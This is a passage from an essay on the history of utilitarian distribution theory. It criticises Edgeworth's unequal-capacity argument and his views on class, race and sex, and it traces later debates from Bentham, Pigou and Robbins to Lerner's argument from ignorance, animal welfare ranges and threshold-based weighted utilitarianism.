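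### The parallel rule for work

Edgeworth treated labour as the reverse of consumption. One person has more capacity for work than another if the same amount of work tires them less, and each addition to that amount also tires them less. Fatigue grows faster as the work goes on. So the most capable worker should take the first increment of work, and the more capable end up doing "so much more work, as to suffer more fatigue".

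Suppose A and B have twelve hours of work to share, and each person's fatigue is the square of their hours, divided by their capacity for work. A's capacity is 2 and B's is 1. If each works six hours, A has 18 units of fatigue and B has 36, for a total of 54. If A works eight hours and B works four, the total falls to 48, but A, the stronger worker, has 32 units, twice as many as B's 16.

Edgeworth then solved the two problems together. Each person consumes until another unit of means would add the same pleasure for everyone, and works until their last unit of fatigue produces just enough means to add one unit of pleasure, whether their own or someone else's.

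He also postulated that capacity for pleasure and capacity for work generally go together, and that both rise with evolution. The same people should therefore have more wealth and more toil. This does not describe the upper classes of any society he admired, and he relaxed the rule for them. He wrote that the work of the higher classes was "different in kind", and so "not to be equated in severity" with that of the lower. In support, he cited the chapter of Livy in which a Roman senator tells rebellious plebeians the fable of the belly and the limbs. But if nobody can compare the two kinds of work, nobody can say that the upper classes do more of it. Edgeworth therefore kept the conclusion that they should have more wealth without testing whether they also did more work.

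Edgeworth applied the same reasoning to schooling. He thought the most advanced people were probably the most capable of further improvement, so "the most advanced should advance most". He dismissed the economist William Thompson's objection that education creates the differences in capacity.

### Mr Pongo, the classes and the sexes

In his 1877 book, Edgeworth wrote that no sound utilitarian ever intended Mr Pongo, a famous gorilla, "to count for one". He thought equality followed from maximising utility in the special case where the beings concerned have the same capacities, whereas Mill had supposed it was part of the meaning of utility.

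"To count for one" has two meanings here. If Pongo has half his keeper's capacity for happiness, he counts for less in that he gets four of the twelve units and the keeper gets eight. But he still counts for one in Mill's sense, because equal pleasures add equally to the total. Edgeworth rejected equal shares and wrote as if this meant rejecting equal weights.

Edgeworth was not certain that Pongo had the smaller capacity. In a passage that Yee quotes, he asked how we know that the gorilla does not take "a superhuman pleasure in simple sensations and muscular movements", and he hoped that advances in psychophysics would settle the matter. So he meant k as a matter of fact, and if Pongo turned out to have twice the keeper's capacity, the same formula would give Pongo the eight units.

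The 1877 book is inconsistent about unequal shares among human beings. Edgeworth thought an aristocracy deserved its privileges in ages when it was more highly evolved, and he placed the cultivated man above both the pauper and the "savage". He suggested that a country might be justified in restricting Chinese labour to prevent what he considered an inferior race from displacing a superior one, though he added that the Chinese might catch up. Yet by the end of the book he reserved privilege for large evolutionary gaps, such as the one between man and ape, and found no reason to depart from equality among classes as close in evolution as what he called "the modern Aryan races".

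Edgeworth's formula gives unequal shares even when capacities are close. If A's capacity is 1.05 and B's is 1, the best division of twelve units is 6.15 and 5.85, which raises the total by only 0.0006 over an even split. If A's capacity is 2, the best division raises it by 0.17, about 280 times as much. Even a slight loss of happiness from the effort of telling A and B apart would wipe out the smaller gain. A strict maximiser therefore has good reason to treat near-equals as equals, which makes Edgeworth's conclusion sounder than his formula alone suggests.

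Edgeworth's tone had changed two years later in *The Hedonical Calculus*. He wrote of a deep sentiment in favour of privilege, "of birth, of talent, and of the male sex", and found its utilitarian ground in "supposed differences of capacity". He argued that rank had once gone with charm and courage, so it had "not unreasonably" received the means to enjoy them, and that skilled and talented people should be paid more partly because they were likely to enjoy more. Men supposedly had a greater capacity for the happiness of action and contemplation. Women had a special capacity for certain kinds of beauty and refinement, which in his view explained why they received luxuries and attentions instead. His support for the claim about men was a couplet spoken by a jilted lover in Tennyson's *Locksley Hall*.

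Edgeworth conceded that some of these applications depend on differences that are "supposed, rather than ascertained". When he concluded that utilitarianism agreed well with the position of women in his day, he said he was taking account of existing opinions about them, "whether true or false". This makes sense if his aim was to explain moral opinion. He was following Sidgwick's method, which supports utilitarianism by showing that familiar moral rules can be derived from it. People who believed that nobles enjoy life more would approve of nobles being rich, and that belief would explain their approval even if the belief were mistaken.

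A shared belief that nobles have a greater capacity for happiness would not justify their wealth. If A and B are in fact alike, the eight-and-four division produces less happiness than an even split, even if everyone believes that A has twice B's capacity, because the total depends on their actual capacities. Edgeworth moved from explaining privilege to recommending it on the same evidence, and that step does not follow from the aim of maximising happiness.

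His most specific recommendation concerned votes. Mill had proposed giving extra votes to the better educated. Edgeworth thought that utilitarians were more likely to approve of plural votes than of equal suffrage, and that people should get extra votes for their capacity for happiness as well as for sagacity. Plural votes would give Spencer's patricians what they wanted. If each of the ninety-nine would gain twice as much happiness as a plebeian from getting their way, they stand to gain 198 units against the hundred plebeians' 100, and giving each patrician two votes would make the vote counts match those totals. Every unit of happiness would still have equal weight. But somebody would also have to certify, before any election, that patricians do gain twice as much, and Edgeworth had no such measurement. He nevertheless advised "very cautiously" applying the principle that every man and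 woman counts for one until there was a measurement, although the lack of one is as much a reason for caution about departing from that principle.

### The least favoured class

Edgeworth then asked how the least favoured class would fare in a utilitarian community. He began with an isolated island where the supply of means is fixed and the only choice is who should emigrate. People should stay if their happiness is greater than the happiness others would gain by taking over their means. On that rule, the least happy people who remain have happiness above zero.

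With twelve units, A and B together have 5.55 units of happiness, and A alone would have 4.97, so B should stay. If the island has only six units, the best shares are four and two, which give a total of 3.47. A alone with all six would have 3.58, so B should leave, even though B's happiness on the island would be 0.69, which is above zero. Edgeworth imagined the emigrants going from Utopia to "Atopia", an unprogressive country where their prospects of happiness might be close to nothing. The least favoured class on his island is therefore happy partly because he has sent away the people who would have been less happy there.

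Baccini says Edgeworth concluded that the lowest class would have positive happiness, but Edgeworth reached this conclusion only for a supply of means that grows little or not at all with population. When more people produce substantially more means, the lowest class might have positive, zero or negative happiness. His uncertainty grew when he considered the happiness of later generations. On his assumptions about heredity, every class above a certain capacity for happiness should have as many children as possible, and every class below it none. He suggested softening this with emigration and Francis Galton's idea of celibate monasteries for the weak, and he warned against sacrificing the present to the future without the highest scientific certainty. But he accepted that maximising happiness might mean sacrificing the happiness of some of the lower classes to that of the higher.

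Edgeworth was certain only that nobody should fall to the point of starvation. He had two reasons, both about total happiness: people near that point do no work, and even before they reach it their suffering outweighs any pleasure it could bring the most favoured. His calculus supplied no definite floor above starvation, so he left that to other fields: "Let Politics and Political Economy fix some such limit above zero." He noted that a lower class living in misery would be politically unstable, and that only some degree of comfort would keep its numbers in check. If his calculus recommended a level of happiness below this floor, population would press against the floor without lowering it.

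According to Baccini, the economist Peter Newman connected the question about the least favoured class with John Rawls, who judged a society's inequalities by what they do for its worst-off members. Baccini is right to reject the comparison, because Edgeworth never claimed that the poor are owed comfort. But Baccini goes too far in calling the floor an "extra-utilitarian" limit. A utilitarian can only choose among arrangements that people are able to sustain. An arrangement that a miserable class would overthrow is not one of these, so a floor set to prevent revolt needs no theory of justice. Such a floor protects the poor only as far as they can cause trouble. A legislator who set it higher, on the ground that everyone deserves a decent life, would be using a principle that Edgeworth had not supplied.

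### Whether the weights come from nature

Baccini traces Edgeworth's unequal weights to nature and not to a theory of justice. This is right about the source of the inequality, but capacities are not weights on happiness, as Edgeworth's own definitions confirm. In 1879 he defined the greatest happiness as the largest possible total of number of people × duration × degree of enjoyment, with no multiplier for who the people are. In *Mathematical Psychics* he stated that anyone who experiences a unit of pleasure for a unit of time is to "count for one".

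Edgeworth's utilitarian total gives no one's happiness a fractional weight, but he described such weights in the same book. For people who are neither wholly selfish nor wholly utilitarian, he wrote, the happiness of others, compared with their own, "counts for a fraction". If B's happiness counts for half in A's calculations, B has a welfare weight of one half. Edgeworth called this impure utilitarianism, and thought that evolution had not yet perfected people's sympathies.

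Newman and Baccini disagree about when the argument went wrong. Newman (2004), in *Edgeworth, Francis Ysidro*, considers the 1877 version "in many ways superior" to the one in *Mind*. In an earlier dictionary entry, which Baccini quotes, Newman contrasted the first book, where people merely differ as individuals, with the Social Darwinism and eugenics that followed. Baccini answers that the premise of a variable capacity for pleasure had poisoned the theory from the beginning, and that the later article only revealed what it implied.

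The rule for distributing means is the same in both works, which supports Baccini's view that they are continuous. But the rule does not specify who has the greater capacity for happiness, and it would give a larger share to a gorilla or a pauper as readily as to an aristocrat if either had more. Edgeworth mostly changed the beliefs he combined with the rule, and he added new rules about who should have children. Newman has a point here, because the 1877 book ended with near-equality among modern classes, whereas in the later article Edgeworth found grounds for privilege in birth and sex. Still, the book's passages on Chinese labour and on the pauper make it less mild than Newman suggests.

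Yee calls Edgeworth's ranking of societies racist and Eurocentric, and also finds a gap in his account of measurement. Edgeworth assumed that people can multiply and divide amounts of pleasure, which requires a true zero as well as a common unit, and Yee finds little or no argument for such a zero in the 1877 book. This leaves Edgeworth's conclusions about who should exist with weaker support than his conclusions about shares. He can divide the twelve units without a true zero, because only gains and losses affect the division, but he needs one to conclude that B should emigrate. B had to leave the six-unit island because Edgeworth treated life in Atopia as worth about nothing. If B's happiness there were −1 instead, the total would be higher with B at home.

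Yee also points out that Edgeworth did not think a society's happiness was just the sum of separate individuals' happiness. People affect one another through friendship, good manners and their companions' means. Suppose that A enjoys living among prosperous neighbours and gains an extra 0.5 ln y of happiness, where y is B's means. The best division is then about 6.9 units for A and 5.1 for B, although neither capacity has changed. If B instead benefited from A's prosperity, the division would move further in A's favour. So when people affect one another's happiness, their capacities alone do not determine their shares.

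In the introduction to *Mathematical Psychics*, Edgeworth described his deductions as very abstract and perhaps only negative, in that they refuted the assumption that utilitarianism necessarily implies equality. This refutation follows from maximisation and the possibility that capacities for happiness differ. *Economics and Ethics meet under the same umbrella* accordingly treats exact utilitarianism as pure theory rather than a practical guide. But removing a presumption in favour of equality does not establish who should get a larger share, so Edgeworth could not have used this result to decide which voters should have two votes.

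## What can be known about differences in capacity

A critic can accept Edgeworth's arithmetic and still refuse to give A eight of the twelve units, because nobody knows whether A has the greater capacity for happiness. Bentham had taken this position ninety years before *The Hedonical Calculus*, in the manuscript that opens with everyone's equal right to happiness. Guidi translates and discusses its second axiom. Since we cannot determine how much happiness different people are capable of, Bentham wrote, we have to start by supposing that they are all capable of the same amount. He claimed only that this would come at least as close to the truth as any other general supposition.

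### The presumption of equal capacity

Bentham thought that people know their own sensitivity to pleasure by introspection but have to guess at other people's from their faces, gestures and conduct, or from what they say about themselves. He considered what they say more deceptive. Guidi also attributes to him the idea that differences in taste balance out. One person gets more pleasure from music and another from food, so their overall capacities may be much the same.

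Differences in people's capacities for particular pleasures mostly balance out if those capacities are unrelated. Suppose there are a hundred kinds of pleasure, and each person has a capacity of either 1 or 2 for each kind, with even chances and no connection between kinds. About 95 people in 100 would then have an average capacity between 1.4 and 1.6. But the differences do not balance out if people who enjoy one thing keenly tend to enjoy everything keenly. Depression often dulls every kind of pleasure, so at least some differences in capacity are general.

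Bentham also had a practical reason for setting such differences aside. He wrote in *Principles of the Civil Code* that "difference of character is inscrutable" and that no two people's circumstances are alike, so a legislator who took these differences into account could not form any general rule. This reason would still hold if psychologists proved that capacities differ, as long as the burden of measuring each citizen's capacity outweighed the benefit.

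Bentham's presumption is about capacity, k, and not the welfare weight, a. It treats everyone's capacity as equal because we lack evidence of differences, and it implies nothing about what people are owed. New evidence could therefore correct it. Edgeworth thought we can already "roughly discriminate" between people's capacities by seeing who is most apt to enjoy the higher pleasures, but the people he considered most apt were mostly people like himself.

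### Capacities that schooling and income create

William Thompson, a wealthy Irish landowner and early socialist, objected that differences in capacity are artificial because education produces them. Kaswan (2008) recounts in *Happiness, Well-Being, and William Thompson's Social(ist) Utilitarianism* that Thompson wrote much of his 1824 *Inquiry* into the distribution of wealth at or near Bentham's house. Thompson accepted Bentham's greatest-happiness principle and argued that a society could satisfy it only under the greatest possible equality.

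Edgeworth replied that hardly anyone would still maintain Thompson's objection "in face of what is known about heredity", but very little was known about heredity in 1879. Even if capacity runs in families, this does not show that the rich have more of it than the poor, or that schooling has no effect.

For a single division of means, it does not matter where capacity comes from. If A has a capacity of 2 because of an expensive education and B, who had no such education, has a capacity of 1, giving eight units to A and four to B still produces the most happiness today. Thompson's objection matters when society is also choosing whom to educate.

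Edgeworth's better reply for that case was to point out that Thompson's egalitarian conclusion follows only if education has diminishing returns, so that doubling someone's schooling less than doubles the improvement. The returns have to diminish quite fast. Suppose schooling creates capacity at a constant rate, and there is enough schooling to create three units of capacity between two identical children. If each child gets 1.5 units, the best division of the twelve units of means is six each, and total happiness is 5.38. If one child gets 2 and the other 1, the total rises to 5.55. If one child gets all 3, that child should also get all the means, and the total is 7.45.

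Equal schooling is best if four times as much schooling only doubles a child's capacity. Equal schooling then still gives each child a capacity of 1.5, and the total is 5.38. Spending everything on one child raises that child's capacity to 2.12, but the total is only 5.27. So Thompson was right that a utilitarian cannot take existing capacities as fixed, but the case for equality then depends on how children respond to schooling.

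The Cambridge economist Arthur Cecil Pigou made a similar argument about income in *The Economics of Welfare*. He conceded that if the rich were inherently able to get more satisfaction from any given income, it would be "seriously doubtful" whether moving income to the poor increased welfare. He also accepted that people who have long been poor may waste a windfall. But he thought a lasting transfer would eventually remove this difference in capacity, especially once a new generation had grown up with the education and tastes to enjoy the higher income.

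Suppose that he is right, and that 25 years of equal shares would raise B's capacity from 1 to 2. An equal split produces 0.17 less happiness each year than a split of eight and four, so the total loss over 25 years is 4.25. After that, both have a capacity of 2, and the equal split produces 7.17 a year instead of 5.55. The extra 1.62 a year makes up the loss within three years. A planner who aimed only to maximise happiness would miss this gain if they took B's present capacity as permanent.

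Guidi finds the same emphasis in Pigou's earlier book, *Wealth and Welfare* (1912). In it, Pigou answered eugenicists that "environments, in short, as well as people, have children", since ideas and institutions pass from one generation to the next. He argued that existing inequalities of income had mostly not arisen from differences in capacity, and that many of those differences were not innate. He did not deny natural differences altogether, and he thought eugenic policies could be justified for what he called extreme defects.

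The size of the inequalities supports Pigou. He estimated that just before the First World War the richest ninth of the British population received nearly half of the national income. Their average income was about eight times that of everyone else. If happiness rises with the logarithm of income, as in the example of A and B, this distribution would maximise happiness only if the rich had about eight times the capacity of other people. The rich saved and paid taxes out of their income, so the gap in consumption was smaller. Still, a utilitarian who doubted that capacities differed by nearly that much could have favoured a large transfer without believing that they were equal.

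### Robbins and the Brahmin

Pigou treated capacity as a fact that economists could reasonably estimate. Lionel Robbins, of the London School of Economics, denied this in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932). He argued that people's choices reveal how each of them ranks the options, but that we cannot compare the size of A's satisfaction with B's by observation, or by introspection, since A has no access to B's mind.

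In a 1938 article on interpersonal comparisons, Robbins retold a story about an Indian official who explained Bentham's system to a high-caste Brahmin. The Brahmin answered that it could not be right, because he was "ten times as capable of happiness" as an untouchable standing nearby. Dividing the twelve units on that basis would give the Brahmin 10.9 and the untouchable 1.1. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin, but he did not see how to refute him by the methods that settle other factual disputes.

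Robbins nevertheless thought that political calculations should usually treat people as if they had equal capacities, and he found the alternative "morally revolting". He thought this assumption came from ethics and that economics could not supply it.

Robbins's doubt is more radical than Bentham's. Bentham thought that capacities exist but are hard to measure, so it makes sense to ask which supposition about them is closest to the truth. If there is no fact about whose capacity is greater, no supposition is closer to the truth than another. Robbins's argument therefore removes the factual support for equal shares as well as unequal ones. But he moved quickly from the lack of a conclusive test to the lack of any evidence. We cannot observe another person's toothache, yet we have good reason to think that it hurts more than a mosquito bite hurts us. Such everyday comparisons are rough, and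 they are little help in comparing two healthy adults who both like money.

### Lerner's argument from ignorance

In *The Economics of Control* (1944), the economist Abba Lerner tried to justify equal incomes by our ignorance of people's capacities. He rejected Robbins's view that it is meaningless to call one person's satisfaction greater than another's, and he accepted that people differ in capacity. But since nobody can tell who has which capacity, he concluded, "the rational procedure is to divide income on an equalitarian basis".

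Suppose that one of A and B has a capacity of 2 and the other a capacity of 1, and that a planner has no idea which is which. If the planner moves from six units each to eight for A and four for B, total happiness rises by 0.17 if A has the greater capacity and falls by 0.52 if B does. The loss is larger than the gain because the units then go to someone who already has more and gets less out of them. If the two possibilities are equally likely, the move lowers total happiness by 0.18 on average.

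Let p be the probability that A has the greater capacity. A's expected capacity is then 2p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + p, and B's is 2 − p. Expected happiness is greatest when shares are proportional to expected capacities. The two expected capacities add up to 3, so A should get 12 × (1 + p) ÷ 3 units, or 4(1 + p).

| Probability that A has the greater capacity | Best share for A | Best share for B | Expected gain over six each |
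|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 6.4 | 5.6 | 0.007 |
| 0.75 | 7 | 5 | 0.042 |
| 0.9 | 7.6 | 4.4 | 0.108 |
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 0.170 |

Equal shares are best only when p is exactly one half. Even weak evidence justifies a slightly unequal division, but not one as unequal as eight and four, which beats an even split only if p is above about 0.75. The gain from acting on weak evidence is also tiny. At p = 0.6, it is about a twenty-fifth of what the planner could gain from certainty.

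Milton Friedman (1947), in *Lerner on the Economics of Control*, thought Lerner's appeal to equal ignorance was too loose and replaced it with an assumption about the population, that people's incomes are statistically independent of their capacities. If everyone were sorted into classes by capacity, every class would then have the same average income. We don't need to know who belongs in which class. Within a class everyone has the same capacity, so diminishing marginal utility makes equal incomes best. If incomes are equal within each class and the averages are the same, everyone's income is equal.

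This proof is rigorous, but it compares equality only with distributions that are unrelated to capacity. If the people with a capacity of 2 already have eight units and the people with a capacity of 1 have four, equalising their incomes reduces total happiness, whether or not the planner knows it. So Friedman's version requires that income be unrelated to capacity, which an ignorant planner may not know. Lerner's version does not require this, but the planner must treat the possible matches of capacities to people as equally likely.

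Both versions hold total income fixed. Lerner knew that redistribution can shrink the total by weakening incentives, and he accepted a compromise between equality and the need for incentives. *Generalized Probabilistic Egalitarianism* (2007) notes that his method can only compare distributions with the same average income, so it cannot weigh the loss in total income against the gain from redistribution.

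Friedman then argued that Lerner's reasoning discredits the aim it was supposed to serve. He imagined that someone invents a way to measure capacity and finds a hundred Americans who are such efficient "pleasure machines" that maximising happiness would require giving each of them ten thousand times the income of the next most efficient person. He asked whether Lerner would accept that division. If not, Lerner had wanted equality all along, and ignorance was only a convenient reason for it. Friedman took the argument largely from the economist Henry Simons.

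A consistent utilitarian can answer that the hundred should have the money. Edgeworth would presumably have agreed, at least if nobody else was near starvation. The example therefore does not refute the argument from ignorance, but it does distinguish two kinds of egalitarian. Some want equal shares only because they do not know who would benefit most, while others would want equal shares even if they knew.

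Friedman also claimed that talk of capacity is "just empty talk" unless someone could conceivably measure it. This is more doubtful, because a question can have an answer that nobody will ever find, such as how many hairs Julius Caesar had on his head when he died. But a utilitarian who relies on ignorance must still think that capacities exist, and so has no reason to refuse evidence about them if it appears.

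Sen (1973), in *On Ignorance and Equal Distribution*, extended Lerner's result beyond simple sums of utility. Stewart (2021), in *Uncertainty, Equality, Fraternity*, sets out the conditions for Sen's result. Each person's utility must have constant or diminishing returns to income, and every way of matching utility functions to people must be equally likely. The measure of social welfare must rise with each person's utility, stay the same when people swap utilities, and not favour inequality. Equal incomes then maximise expected social welfare on any such measure, including the sum and measures that give extra importance to the worse off.

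The theorem assumes equal welfare weights, because it requires that swapping utilities make no difference, which is Bentham's anonymity. Equal weights do not follow from ignorance about people's capacities. If p is one half but A has a welfare weight of 2 and B a weight of 1, the best division is again eight units for A and four for B. Someone who thinks that nobles matter more than commoners can admit to knowing nothing about their capacities and still give nobles the larger share.

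### Balanced evidence or a rule of fairness

The economist I. M. D. Little objected to Lerner that "from complete ignorance nothing but complete ignorance can follow". On this view, a planner who knows nothing about A and B has no more reason to set p at 0.5 than at any other number. Lerner's defender can reply that any other number would favour A or B for no reason. For example, a planner who knows only their names and sets p at 0.6 is treating the name "A" as evidence.

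But a planner can also treat the names alike by not choosing a single probability. Stewart models complete ignorance as the set of all possible probabilities. In the example, p could then be anything from 0 to 1, and the best share for A could be anything from four units to eight. One rule permits any option that is best for at least one of the probabilities. This rule permits six units each, but it also permits eight for A and four for B, or the reverse. It does not permit nine for A, because no probability makes that best. So complete ignorance does have some consequences, contrary to Little, but it still permits very unequal shares.

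A much more extreme division is permissible in Stewart's own example. Two people share $100. One has utility equal to income and the other has utility equal to the square root of income, but nobody knows which is which. Giving one of them $99.75 and the other 25 cents yields a total of 100.25 if the guess is right and about 10.2 if it is wrong, compared with 57.1 for an equal split. This division is still permissible because someone who feels certain of the guess would expect it to produce the highest total.

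A cautious planner could instead choose the division with the best worst case, a rule called maximin. Giving A and B six units each guarantees a total of 5.38, whichever has the greater capacity, while giving them eight and four could produce only 4.85. Sen and others proved, without assuming anything about probabilities, that equal shares are generally best under this rule. But the rule can be absurdly cautious. Stewart points out that a planner who follows it would choose a guaranteed payoff of a millionth of a unit over an option that pays an astronomical amount in 99 out of 100 cases and a tenth of a millionth in the other. So justifying equal shares under complete ignorance requires either equal probabilities or unusual caution. Such caution is an attitude to risk, and not obviously a view about what people are owed.

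A planner may know real people's ages, jobs and medical histories, and some of this information is probably slightly related to their capacity for happiness. Suppose that it raises p to 0.6. The planner could still have several reasons to give A and B six units each, all of which concern only happiness. The gain of 0.007 may be too small to justify the assessment. People would exaggerate their enjoyment if they could get money by doing so, and officials might overestimate the capacity of people from their own class.

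But the planner might think that such evidence should not affect anyone's share even if it were reliable and easy to get. Then the symmetry between A and B is a rule of fairness. Tesfatsion reads the literature that began with Lerner as showing that equal shares are fair because they maximise expected welfare in a contractarian "original position". In this imagined situation, people choose principles without knowing facts about themselves, and here they treat every match of tastes to people as equally likely. The ignorance is then deliberately imposed to keep certain facts from influencing the choice, and someone has to decide which facts those are.

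The planner's reaction to new evidence shows which kind of symmetry the original equal split relied on. If the planner would move to 6.4 and 5.6 on learning that p is 0.6, and assessment takes no resources, then the equality depended only on the facts and the aim of maximising happiness, as it does in Bentham's second axiom. If the planner would stay at six each, the equality depended on a judgement about what A and B are owed, as does Robbins's revulsion at the Brahmin.

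### Happier people and generous raters

Researchers have much more evidence about happiness than Bentham had, most of it from surveys that ask people to rate their lives on a numerical scale. Suppose A and B have the same income and get the same raise, and A's rating goes up by two points while B's goes up by one. A may have twice B's capacity for happiness, or the raise may have affected them equally and A uses more of the scale. Edgeworth adopted the psychologist Alexander Bain's rule of taking identical outward signs as evidence of identical feelings. Applied to these ratings, that rule assumes that A and B use the scale in the same way.

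In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (2023), Daniel Benjamin and colleagues tested whether people use rating scales differently. They gave about 3,350 online workers questions that should have the same answer for everyone, such as how good a described person's life is or how a simple image looks. People who rate the same thing differently are probably using the scale differently. The researchers found substantial differences, which were related to demographic characteristics. Correcting for them changed some standard results about well-being but not others.

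If the calibration questions showed that A's ratings are 1.5 times as spread out as B's, correcting for this would make A's two extra points worth 1.33 of B's. The best division would then be 6.9 units for A and 5.1 for B, instead of 8 and 4. But the correction assumes that A and B see the same image in the same way, and that someone who spreads out their ratings of images spreads out their ratings of happiness equally.

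Some evidence suggests that people differ in how much pain they feel, not only in how they rate it. In a 2003 experiment, Robert Coghill and colleagues applied the same 49 °C heat to the legs of 17 volunteers, whose pain ratings ranged from about 1 to almost 9 out of 10. Brain scans showed that the people who gave high ratings had more frequent and stronger activity in several areas of the cortex associated with pain, including the anterior cingulate cortex. A difference in how people use the rating scale would not obviously explain this.

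Robbins wrote in his *Essay* that testing people's blood would be a test of blood, "not satisfaction", and by the same reasoning a scan tests only brain activity. This is too strict, because the scan and the rating are separate signs that agree, and such agreement is how we usually find out about things we cannot observe directly. But the scan does not show that someone who gives a rating of 8 feels twice as much pain as someone who gives a 4, and a planner would need such a ratio to set shares. Moreover, the experiment measured sensitivity to heat, and a person who feels burns intensely does not necessarily get more happiness from an extra thousand dollars.

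We can therefore reasonably believe that people differ both in what they feel and in how they report it. Neither study gives a figure for anyone's k, which concerns how much happiness a person gets from their means. Knowing exactly how happy someone is would not give us that figure either, because a happy person may just have more money, better health or kinder friends.

### Welfare ranges and moral status

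Differences between species are probably larger than differences between people, and researchers have tried to estimate them. In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities published estimates of the welfare ranges of eleven kinds of animals, from a project led by the philosopher Bob Fischer. An animal's welfare range is the distance between the best and the worst its life can be at a given moment, with a human's range set at 1. The researchers assumed that welfare consists of pleasure and pain and that equal amounts of welfare matter equally, whichever animal experiences them.

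The researchers began with a list of more than ninety traits that might be related to how intensely an animal can feel, such as play and anxiety-like behaviour, and searched the scientific literature for evidence of each trait in each species. They then used several different models to estimate welfare ranges from the traits, combined the results, and adjusted them for the probability that the animal feels anything at all.

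| Animal | Median estimate (human = 1) | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chicken | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Octopus | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |

The intervals are so wide that the medians can be misleading. The chicken's upper figure is more than four hundred times its lower one, and the octopus and the shrimp might have wider welfare ranges than humans. The results also depend on which traits are chosen and how the models count them. If a trait such as play has little to do with the intensity of feeling, we learn little about how much pigs can suffer by finding that they play.

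A welfare range is an estimate of capacity, but it measures only how far an animal's welfare can rise and fall, while k also concerns how much welfare a given amount of means produces. Suppose ten dollars spent on better housing would raise a chicken's welfare by 30% of its range and a person's by 1% of theirs. At the median estimate of the chicken's range, the chicken gains 0.10 and the person 0.01, so the money does ten times as much good for the chicken, despite its smaller range. At the lower estimate of 0.002, the chicken gains only 0.0006, and the person should get the money. Both conclusions follow from factual estimates and the aim of maximising welfare, with every welfare weight at 1.

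The philosopher Shelly Kagan instead argues in *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019) that animals count morally but people have a higher moral status, because of psychological capacities such as the ability to plan a life and act on reasons. On his view, the same gain in welfare matters more when it goes to a person than to a chicken. In the notation used here, Kagan gives the chicken a smaller *a*. If its status were a tenth of a person's, its gain of 0.10 would count for 0.01, and the person and the chicken would have equally strong claims to the ten dollars.

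Kagan argues for differences in status partly from principles of distribution. Many people think we have special reason to help those who are worse off. A mouse's life contains far less welfare than almost any human life, so if mice had the same status as people, we might have to devote enormous resources to raising mice towards our level. Kagan finds this unbelievable and concludes that mice must have a lower status. But a utilitarian who only adds up welfare gives no priority to the worse off, and so does not need a lower status for mice to avoid this conclusion.

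Under Kagan's weights, a smaller gain for a person can count for more than a larger gain for a chicken, so the weights can't be derived solely from the claim that more welfare is better. They also depend on a view about how much each individual matters. The same psychological differences can count twice under these weights, since a richer mind may both widen an animal's welfare range and raise its status.

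People differ in these capacities too, so status could seem to vary between people, as it did for Spencer's patrician. Kagan replies that a workable morality would recognise only a few broad levels of status and put people at the same level. This rule avoids ranking human beings, but the psychological differences between them do not establish where one level ends and the next begins.

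## Weights that come from choosing a unit of happiness

Edgeworth used the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice, which psychologists call a just-noticeable difference, as a common unit of happiness. In 1879 he wrote, "Just-perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable". If he was right, we could measure people's happiness by counting noticeable steps up from zero, and nobody would have to decide how much each person's happiness should count. Economists have since turned the idea into a theorem that gives each person a weight based on what that person can notice.

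### Edgeworth's argument for the unit

In *Mathematical Psychics*, Edgeworth called the equality of these steps "a first principle incapable of proof", but he offered some support for it. Suppose someone prefers one just-noticeable pleasure to another. The preferred pleasure must then be greater, so Edgeworth thought it had to contain at least two noticeable steps and could not be a smallest step. He compared the principle to the rule in probability theory that we should treat cases as equally likely when we see no relevant difference between them.

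This argument works only if a single mind feels both pleasures and prefers the greater. Nobody feels both A's smallest step and B's. A's smallest step could contain ten times as much pleasure as B's, even though neither can divide their own step any further. Edgeworth extended the principle to all sentient beings anyway. The economist William Stanley Jevons had applied mathematics to each person's own pleasures but refused to compare different people's. Edgeworth replied that people face the same kinds of difficulty when they estimate their own pleasures. Inferring other people's pleasures is less accurate than feeling our own, but he thought averaging over many people could make up for this.

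Averaging removes random errors, but it would not solve a problem that Jevons described. Narens and Luce (1983) quote his remark that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible than another, and that we could never discover this if the ratio were the same "in all directions". A person with such a mind would feel every pleasure a thousand times as strongly, including the smallest noticeable one. They would have as many noticeable steps of pleasure as anyone else, so counting steps would miss the difference in capacity.

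### Preferences with a threshold

Economics textbooks usually assume that indifference is transitive: someone indifferent between x and y, and between y and z, is also indifferent between x and z. In 1956 the mathematical psychologist Luce gave an example to show why this is unrealistic. Hardly anyone can taste one extra grain of sugar in a cup of coffee, so most people are indifferent between any number of grains and one more. If their indifference were transitive, they would not care whether the cup contained no sugar or a whole bowl of it.

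Luce replaced the textbook assumption with a semiorder, in which person i prefers x to y exactly when

uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y) > δᵢ.

Here δᵢ is the person's just-noticeable difference, or threshold. Psychologists commonly set it at the change a person detects 75% of the time. In 1834 Ernst Weber proposed that the smallest noticeable change in a stimulus is proportional to the stimulus. By this rule, someone who can just tell 100 grams from 102 can just tell 1,000 grams from 1,020. In their 2016 draft, Argenziano and Gilboa show that Weber's rule amounts to a fixed threshold on a logarithmic scale.

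A threshold lets us measure how strong a preference is. If x is better than y by more than four thresholds, and y is better than z by at most two, then the person prefers x to y more strongly than they prefer y to z. This holds for every utility function that represents the same choices with the same threshold.

The number of thresholds also doesn't depend on the unit we use to record someone's utility, because changing the unit changes the threshold in the same proportion.

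### Why the weights are inverse thresholds

Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, derive a weighted sum from these thresholds. They assume that each person has a semiorder over their own bundle of goods, and that society has a semiorder over everybody's bundles, with a threshold of δ₀. They add one axiom, Consistency: if two allocations differ only in what one person receives, society prefers one of them exactly when that person does. Society must therefore respond to exactly those changes in a person's bundle that the person would notice.

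They prove that under Consistency, social value rises continuously with each person's utility and, apart from a constant, equals

W = (δ₀/δ₁)u₁ + (δ₀/δ₂)u₂ + … + (δ₀/δₙ)uₙ

on any grid of allocations where each person's utilities differ by whole numbers of thresholds. Between the points of the grid, W need not follow the sum exactly.

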